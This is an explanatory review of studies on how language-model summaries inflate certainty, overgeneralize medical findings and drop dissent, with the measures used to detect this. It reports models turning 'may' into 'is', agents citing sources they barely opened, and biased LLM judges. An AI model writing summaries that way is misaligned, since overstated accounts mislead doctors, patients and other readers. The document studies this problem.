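# Do AI summaries remove doubt, mixed feelings and minority views from their sources?

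## What a summary can lose and how the loss is measured

Automatic summarization means using a computer program to produce a shorter version of a text. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, now do much of this work. They summarize scientific papers, medical notes, product reviews, news, public consultations and interviews, and many people who act on the summaries never open the originals. In much of the research on these summaries, researchers look for invented statements. More recently, some have studied whether summaries lose their sources' doubt, mixed feelings and minority views, and whether they do so in a consistent direction.

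An invented case shows the kind of loss at issue. A clinic manager writes:

> Waiting times have fallen since March, which may be due to the new online booking system, though two extra nurses also started that month. Nine of the eleven staff want to keep the system. Our receptionist is relieved that the phones are quiet and misses the patients who used to ring. The pharmacist wants the old system back, because older patients have stopped asking about their medicines.

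A fluent summary might read:

> Waiting times have fallen since the clinic introduced online booking in March. Staff want to keep the system, and the receptionist is relieved that the phones are quiet.

The manager's text supports every statement in the summary, so a fact-checker would find nothing false. But a reader will think that the booking system shortened the waits, that the receptionist is simply pleased, and that the staff agree.

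### Four kinds of loss

A summary can lose doubt by dropping a hedge, which is a word or phrase that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "certainty distortion" for a change in how certain a claim sounds after rewriting. Inflation makes the claim sound more certain, and deflation makes it sound less certain.

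A finding's scope is the people, times and places it covers. If the summary had read "Online booking shortens waits at clinics", it would have presented a result from one clinic in one spring as a general rule, an error called overgeneralization.

The receptionist's relief and regret are an example of ambivalence, which means having positive and negative feelings about the same thing at once. A single scale from negative to positive puts ambivalence and indifference at the same midpoint, so a measure of ambivalence has to score the two feelings separately. Dropping the regret also causes a sentiment shift, a change in overall tone between source and summary.

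Finally, the summary loses the spread of opinion. The pharmacist holds a minority view, an opinion that few contributors share. Representativeness is how well a summary captures one contributor's opinion. Here it is high for the nine supporters and close to zero for the pharmacist. Selecting and wording material this way can amount to framing, which favours one interpretation of the same facts.

### Omission and alteration

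The summary omits the pharmacist's objection and alters the finding about waiting times by dropping its "may". Whether a loss counts as omission or alteration can depend on the unit that a researcher counts. Leaving out the receptionist's regret is an omission if the unit is a single statement, but an alteration if the unit is the receptionist's whole opinion.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measure missing diagnoses separately from changes in doubt when they score clinical text. Each unit they score is a diagnosis with its certainty cue, such as "possible pneumonia". They first check whether "pneumonia" appears in the output. If it does, they check whether the level of doubt is the same. A model that dropped half the uncertain diagnoses but kept the original level of doubt in the rest would score badly on the first step and perfectly on the second.

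Every summary has to leave something out, so omission is not a fault in itself. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined summarizing as "content reduction by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source", and argued that importance depends on who will read the summary and for what. On that view, no single summary of the clinic manager's text could suit everyone. A director deciding whether to renew the booking contract needs to know about the pharmacist's objection, but a patient checking the opening hours does not.

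*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same stays. The model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as unrelated to anything in the summary and only 5.9% as directly stated there. Because clinicians leave out so much, finding a harmful omission requires judging what mattered, whereas a checker can find an invented statement by comparing each claim in the summary with the source. Omissions may well be the larger problem. *OmitEHR* cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions. The paper's own detector learns what matters from what clinicians included in the past. This is a sensible approach, but if clinicians habitually left out doubt, the detector would learn not to flag its absence.

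### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source, the instruction and the words already written. The program then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. This procedure doesn't require a record of the source's claims or how firmly the author held each one. Many of the systems that Sparck Jones surveyed copied whole sentences, so they could omit a caveat, but any sentence they kept still had its "may". A language model rewrites the source, so it can alter claims as well as omit them.

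It is unsettled why rewriting might favour certainty. Belem and colleagues rule out random sampling as the explanation, because distortion rose when they made the models choose the most likely token every time. They suggest that models may pick up the confident style of science journalism from their training text. Another possible cause is post-training, when developers tune a model toward answers that people prefer, which may reward decisive wording. The study's experiments do not establish either cause.

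### When a loss is systematic

Any one summary can drop a "may" by accident. To call the loss systematic, a study has to show that the errors tend in the same direction, recur across models, and exceed the human baseline, which is how often people introduce the same distortion when doing the same task.

Suppose that 30 of 100 summaries raise the certainty of their source, 10 lower it and 60 leave it unchanged. Distortion is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. The inflation-to-deflation ratio, which measures the lean, is 30/10, or 3. If 20 summaries raise the certainty and 20 lower it, distortion is still 40% but the ratio is 1, so the errors don't push readers in either direction overall.

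A ratio should also be reported with its counts. If each error were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries, while one at least as uneven as 6 to 2, which is the same ratio, would occur nearly three times in ten. The choice of sources also affects the ratio, because a summary can't make a flatly certain text more certain and can make a heavily hedged one only a little less certain.

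When several models' summaries lean the same way, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations, because models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Neither study examined summaries. If errors in summaries are also correlated, three models with the same lean are closer to one observation than to three. The shared lean would still matter to readers who hope to avoid it by switching models.

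Summaries written by people usually lose or change something too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind. Another was uncertainty recorded as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. In science news, Belem and colleagues' measure found changed certainty in 23.9% of human-written versions and in 44% to 75% of versions by five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That gap is only suggestive, because the journalists had more context than the models and different aims. A proper baseline would give people and models the same source and the same instruction.

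### Word lists, classifiers and LLM judges

The easiest way to measure lost doubt is to count hedges in the source and in the summary, but the result depends on which hedges are listed. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became rarer after summarization and formal ones became more frequent, so a researcher with a list of only formal hedges would have concluded that doubt had grown. Counting words also misses how grammar changes their meaning. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, found that a keyword count scored "never absolutely totally confident" as high certainty. In interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the same method gave a correlation of 0.85 between negative and emphatic language, which fell to 0.21 when a language model classified each sentence in context.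 Some doubt contains no listed word, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) cite in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*.

A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, then scores new ones. It handles context better, but Belem and colleagues found that two such classifiers gave nearly all scientific text a high certainty score. That left little room for scores to rise, so classifiers like these will tend to miss summaries that sound more certain than their sources.

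An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human raters. It can assess a whole passage and explain its verdict, and recent studies rely on it heavily, but it can be biased. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) on pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the decided pairs, and in 57% after the researchers forced all summaries to a fixed length. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judge answer "equal" and making it reflect on each criterion first reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

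Small LLM judges may also be biased against human-written summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and found that they rarely chose the human-written summary over the machine-written one. This is a reason for caution about any human baseline that rests on an LLM's preference.

An LLM judge that penalizes hedging would be the worst kind for studying lost doubt, because it would prefer a summary that overstates its source's certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The share of GPT-4's correct answers that Llama 3 8B accepted fell from 95% to 48%. For the larger Llama 3 70B, it fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges went by correctness. LLM judges can also favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations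 in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ratings by GPT-4V and counted 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in rejected answers of similar length. These are old models, and researchers have to test each new judge for bias in either direction.

LLM judges are also poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair differing by one planted error, and recorded how often a judge scored the flawed note lower (chance would give 0.5). Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt did not produce usable detection. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2%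 of sound notes. If an LLM judge reports no missing dissent, that is therefore weak evidence that none is missing.

### Human raters and their agreement

Researchers still check the other methods against human ratings, but human raters disagree with one another. The share of cases on which two raters agree overstates their consistency, because some of that agreement is due to chance. Suppose each rater marks 80 of 100 summaries "unchanged" and 20 "changed". If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on an average of 68% of the summaries (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing observed agreement minus chance agreement by one minus chance agreement. If the two raters agree on 84 summaries, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

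Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences for Lin and colleagues reached 0.65. Clear written criteria seem to help. In the work of Fox and colleagues, two models grading the severity of errors agreed at 0.18 without a rubric, and another pair, grading different items, reached 0.66 with one. Certainty is harder to judge consistently. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles many raters. One person's verdict on one pair is therefore weak evidence, while an average over many people is steadier. Their LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, saw each pair unlabelled and in both orders. It tracked that average somewhat better than the typical single rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34.

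If raters err at random in both directions, they report some changes that did not occur, which can raise the distortion rate. Their errors also pull the inflation-to-deflation ratio toward 1. A ratio clearly above or below 1 is therefore stronger evidence than a high distortion rate, provided the raters are not biased in one direction.

### Why standard scores miss a dropped "possibly"

Most summarization research uses none of these methods to look for lost doubt. It relies on general scores of similarity to a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in context.

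If the reference is "The shadow is possibly pneumonia", the summary "The shadow is pneumonia" scores 0.89 on the simplest version of ROUGE, which balances the share of the summary's words found in the reference (four of four) with the share of the reference's words found in the summary (four of five). The faithful paraphrase "The shadow might be pneumonia" scores 0.60 because it shares only three of its five words with the reference. In a 100-word summary, a single missing "possibly" would lower the score by about half a percentage point.

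Embedding-based scores avoid the penalty for paraphrase, but they mostly measure topic. Truong and colleagues found that MPNet, a widely used embedding model, rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to a sentence stating that there is no doubt of it (0.78). Retraining on examples of negation and hedging lowered the similarity to the hoax sentence to 0.39, so the problem is not inherent in the method. These scores can also miss large omissions. In a worked example in *Sci2Pol* (2025), deleting whole sections of a policy brief hardly changed its BERTScore. On the spread of opinion, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that existing scores do not adequately penalise a summary for crediting a statement to the wrong speaker.

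Du and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarize clinical documents and rewrite them for patients, then applied both kinds of measurement. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, stayed between 82% and 86% in every condition, but the models preserved the original level of certainty in 34% to 63% of the diagnoses they kept.

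## Summaries of scientific papers: findings stated too broadly

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models overgeneralize published scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. All 100 full articles reported clinical studies.

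The study began in January 2024 with four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers tested the other six in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Newer frontier models have since replaced all ten.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

Two researchers labelled each text as either "restricted" or "generalized". A text counted as generalized if at least one statement of its results was a generic, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

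"Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" or "75%" to limit it. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

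Changing a finding from the past tense to the present extends it from the people studied to everyone. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

A summary can also turn a description into advice. One abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

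Advice was a minor part of the problem. When the four older models were simply asked to summarize the 200 abstracts, they added recommendations in 19 of 800 summaries and removed them in 30. They added generic claims in 148 summaries and removed them in 62.

A third researcher relabelled 100 of the texts without knowing where each came from. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.79 and 0.95, which is high for judgments about wording.

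### How often each model did it

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. Each figure below is the number of a model's summaries that contained a generalized conclusion, minus 20. A model that broadened as many conclusions as it narrowed would score zero.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
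| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |

The last three rows show the paper's best-known result, that the worst three models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. LLaMA 3.3's 73 is close to the maximum of 80, the number of abstracts that had a restricted conclusion to broaden.

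That imbalance also makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. With the plain request, the six newer models broadened 210 conclusions and narrowed 18, a ratio of nearly 12 to one. But they had 480 chances to broaden a conclusion and only 120 to narrow one. They broadened 44% of the conclusions they could have broadened and narrowed 15% of those they could have narrowed, so broadening was still more common, but by closer to three to one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the two rates were almost equal, at 18% and 15%.

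The effect is also mostly limited to medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion, which left little to broaden. With the plain request, the number of generalized conclusions in the older models' summaries of these abstracts ranged from five fewer than in the originals (LLaMA 2) to three more (GPT-4 Turbo), calculated by subtracting the medical counts from the totals. The researchers did not test the newer models on these abstracts.

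### The comparison with human writers

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries written by medical experts for clinicians in the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalized conclusion, but the models' summaries did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

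LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained a generalized conclusion about four and a half times as often as the 100 medical abstracts did (89% versus 20%), but the odds ratio was 32. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds were 20/80, or 0.25, for the abstracts and 89/11, or about 8.1, for the summaries. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives about 32.

The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which most readers will take to mean five times as often. Suppose 40 of 100 human summaries contained a generalized conclusion. That ratio would then imply that about 76 of 100 model summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The ends of the confidence interval would imply 67 and 84.

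The figure also combines models with very different results. Compared with the digest, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The GPT-4 Turbo result (p = 0.017) was not significant at the 0.0125 threshold the researchers set to account for multiple tests. The comparison did not include any Claude models, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

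The digest is also an atypical human baseline, because its writers are experts addressing other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to promote research, may broaden findings more. For example, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, about their own study, announced that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the researchers had not assessed whether any conclusion was inaccurate.

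### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". It raised the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's figure rose from 26 to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 11 to 4. A prompt that told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall, though it raised the figures for DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o.

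Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they did not test this idea. A simpler possible explanation is summary length. A single generalized statement is enough for a whole summary to be labeled as generalized, so a prompt that produces longer summaries gives a model more chances to include one. The analysis did not control for length.

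Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always takes the most likely word, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues, however, found that certainty distortion rose when models always chose the most likely word. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right, but a low temperature is not a dependable remedy. Most people also use chatbots through websites that don't let them change the temperature.

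### Is a broader sentence an overclaim?

Some generic claims, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", are justified. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this. They measured only whether a summary went beyond its source, reasoning that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what that text claims.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch objects that this method measures changes in wording and cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that researchers routinely generalize much further in the discussion sections of their own papers, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary.

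The objection is weaker for the abstracts, because the models had no discussion section to draw on, so any broader claim came from their training or had no basis. It is stronger against the way the study counted changes of tense. For the older models, the paper reports how many summaries showed each kind of broadening. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number that changed from past to present tense equals the number counted as overgeneralizing. So the label seems to have depended on whether a text stated any result in the present tense.

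Some of the resulting cases are trivial. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" but kept the population and the comparison with people who had no surgery. Other cases are serious. An abstract on women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents a correlation as a cause. The study gives both kinds of case the same weight, so its rates are good evidence that models loosen the wording of medical abstracts, but much weaker evidence of how often a reader would be misinformed.

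### How people and models read generics

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, studied how readers interpret such sentences. They recruited 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Six were generics, six were in the past tense and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

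Across all the groups, generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A lay reader is therefore likely to take a generic more broadly than the scientist who wrote it intended, and a model that replaces a restricted finding with a generic makes that difference larger.

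The same data suggest that the change of tense matters less to the public than was assumed in the 2025 study. Changing a generic statement to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing, which weakens the earlier paper's recommendation that developers make chatbots report results in the past tense. A summary that only changes "reduced" to "reduces" therefore probably does lay readers little additional harm.

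Differences of a third or half a point on a five-point scale are modest, and the study measured ratings of isolated sentences, not decisions. The dulaglutide summary could do more harm than these ratings suggest, because it dropped the dose and duration as well as changing the grammar, and the experiment did not test such omissions. A doctor or patient could not tell from the summary that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

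The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. Most people preferred "this study suggests". Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics because they overrate them. However, DeepSeek read generics more broadly than any other group but picked the bare generic only 4% of the time, which counts against this explanation.

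### Have newer models become worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more. Their figures mostly support this within model families. With the plain request, LLaMA's score rose from 31 to 69 between versions, and Claude's rose from −1 to 11 and then 20. But ChatGPT-4.5 (21) and DeepSeek (26) both scored below the older GPT-4 Turbo (30) and LLaMA 2 (31). The researchers suspect that post-training is responsible, but their study did not test this. Ten models from about two years are too few to establish a trend, and later evidence does not extend it.

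Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the same generalizations did not reliably appear. Grawitch notes that this was an informal check on a single paper.

Larger tests of 2026 models have measured related faults. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five collections of documents, including science news. Human raters scored the human summaries higher on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. In science news, however, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source, because the writers had added background from elsewhere. Their scores recovered when the check allowed outside knowledge. How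 human summaries compare with the models' can therefore depend on whether the measure penalizes all additions or only false ones.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were the main fault in summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An unsupported claim may be an overgeneralization or an invention, so this result doesn't show whether the errors tend to make findings broader.

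*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) comes closest to testing scope itself. It studied research agents, which search for documents and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, GPT-5-mini went through the cited documents twice, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. GPT-5 then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair compression of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 meant that an important qualification was missing.

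Different systems repeatedly stated findings too broadly, the fault that Peters and Chin-Yee had counted. One report claimed that a family of image-recognition models needs "substantially fewer parameters" and is less prone to overfitting. The cited papers found some advantages in particular comparisons, but also reported that these models can overfit more when training data are scarce.

On 65 questions about AI research, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more in a sample of 73 conclusions. Still, the method partly answers Grawitch's objection, because the scores depend on whether the evidence warrants the claim. The results can't show whether models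 have become worse, since the researchers tested no earlier versions of these systems. They also tested no human-written reports, and the scale doesn't record conclusions that are too cautious. Combining many documents is also harder than summarizing one.

Part of the trouble was that the agents had hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to calibrate their claims to the evidence, or with both. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

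| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Telling models to fit each claim to its evidence helped here, whereas telling them to avoid inaccuracies backfired in the 2025 study for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in the earlier study also had the whole text, so access to it can't explain the difference. The wording might, because the first instruction gives a model something specific to do, while the second doesn't identify which changes count as inaccurate. The models and measures also differ between the two studies, and testing both instructions on the same models and abstracts would show which of these differences matters.

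## Rewriting scientific and radiology sentences: "may" becomes "is"

A rewrite can keep a finding's dose, duration and population and still make it sound better established than it is. To isolate this error, Belem and colleagues gave language models one sentence at a time, leaving very little to omit. In one source sentence, the happiness of having a child "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite paraphrased this as "is strongest during the first experience".

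### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source and its rewrite is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The upward rate is the share of pairs with δ above zero, and the downward rate is the share with δ below zero. The distortion rate is their sum, so it counts even the smallest changes.

The researchers could not measure c(x) directly from a text, so they estimated δ by comparing the texts in each pair. GPT-5.4-mini judged each pair unlabelled and in both orders, each time choosing one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". If both verdicts favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker one counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged. Verdicts conflicted in 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and the task. When GPT-5.1 reviewed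 the conflicting pairs, it called half of them ties and could not settle another third, so counting them as unchanged seems reasonable.

In the human check, 129 raters each judged 20 of 240 scientific pairs, giving about 11 ratings per pair. The judge tracked the average rating better than a typical single rater did. However, people could take part only if they chose the majority's answer on at least four of five practice pairs, so the sample probably excluded some readers with unusual ideas of what sounds certain. The check included no radiology sentences.

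Belem and colleagues also tested the judge on scientific findings that two other models had edited to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, using 100 pairs of original and edited findings for each. With an earlier version of its prompt, the judge detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. It also reported a change in 13 of the 100 equally certain pairs, nine upward and four downward. False alarms at that rate could account for much of the study's lowest distortion rates, but could not produce its highest ones.

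### How often certainty changed

The sources were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every finding and sentence. In a second task, they rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified the X-ray sentences for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed in certainty. The last two columns give the inflation-to-deflation ratio, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

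| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

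Every model changed certainty more often in science than in radiology. The researchers suggest that models saw many general scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar wordings, but have no prior information about a particular patient's X-ray. The prompts could also explain the difference. The prompt for scientific paraphrases told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which makes it harder to keep an "appears to". The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such rule, and the one for radiology simplifications told models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Because the same prompts weren't tested in both fields, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the subject matter and how much from the instructions.

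The study's best-known figure, that up to 75% of outputs distort certainty, includes pairs that the judge rated only slightly different. When the researchers counted only the "clearly" verdicts, the distortion rate in news rewriting was between 4.3% and 15.6%. A trained classifier found changes in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites, 25% to 36% of the scientific paraphrases and 3% to 13% of the radiology rewrites. These figures may be too low, because such classifiers tend to miss increases in certainty. Small changes in certainty are therefore common in these rewrites and large ones are not, but the measured rate depends heavily on the judge and the threshold.

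### Which way the errors lean

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the stricter count, four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases as clear decreases.

The two exceptions in science were gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In radiology, gpt-5.4-nano leaned most strongly of the five models toward raising certainty, while Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Llama's radiology result depends on the judge, because the classifier scored 11.8% of its paraphrases as more certain than their sources and only 1.2% as less certain.

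To check whether the mix of sources explained the lean toward certainty, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. In science, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences, but lowered that of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the already confident sentences. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate". The two groups were the same size, so the mix of sources can't fully explain the lean.

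Shortening explains some of the added certainty. Hedges take up words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news versions within one word of their source's length, several models still raised certainty in 45% to 55% of cases. They replaced tentative wording with firmer wording of about the same length, such as "suggest" with "show".

### Larger models and the most likely wording

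The researchers then tested larger models from three of the families, but only on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table splits each distortion rate into upward and downward distortions. The downward rates are the totals minus the published upward rates.

| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
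| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In the Claude family, larger models changed certainty less often when rewriting news, and nearly all of the difference came from fewer increases. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as gpt-5.4-nano, but its news rewrites were twice as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. Its radiology paraphrases were nearly six times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse, raising certainty more often in news and lowering it somewhat more often in radiology.

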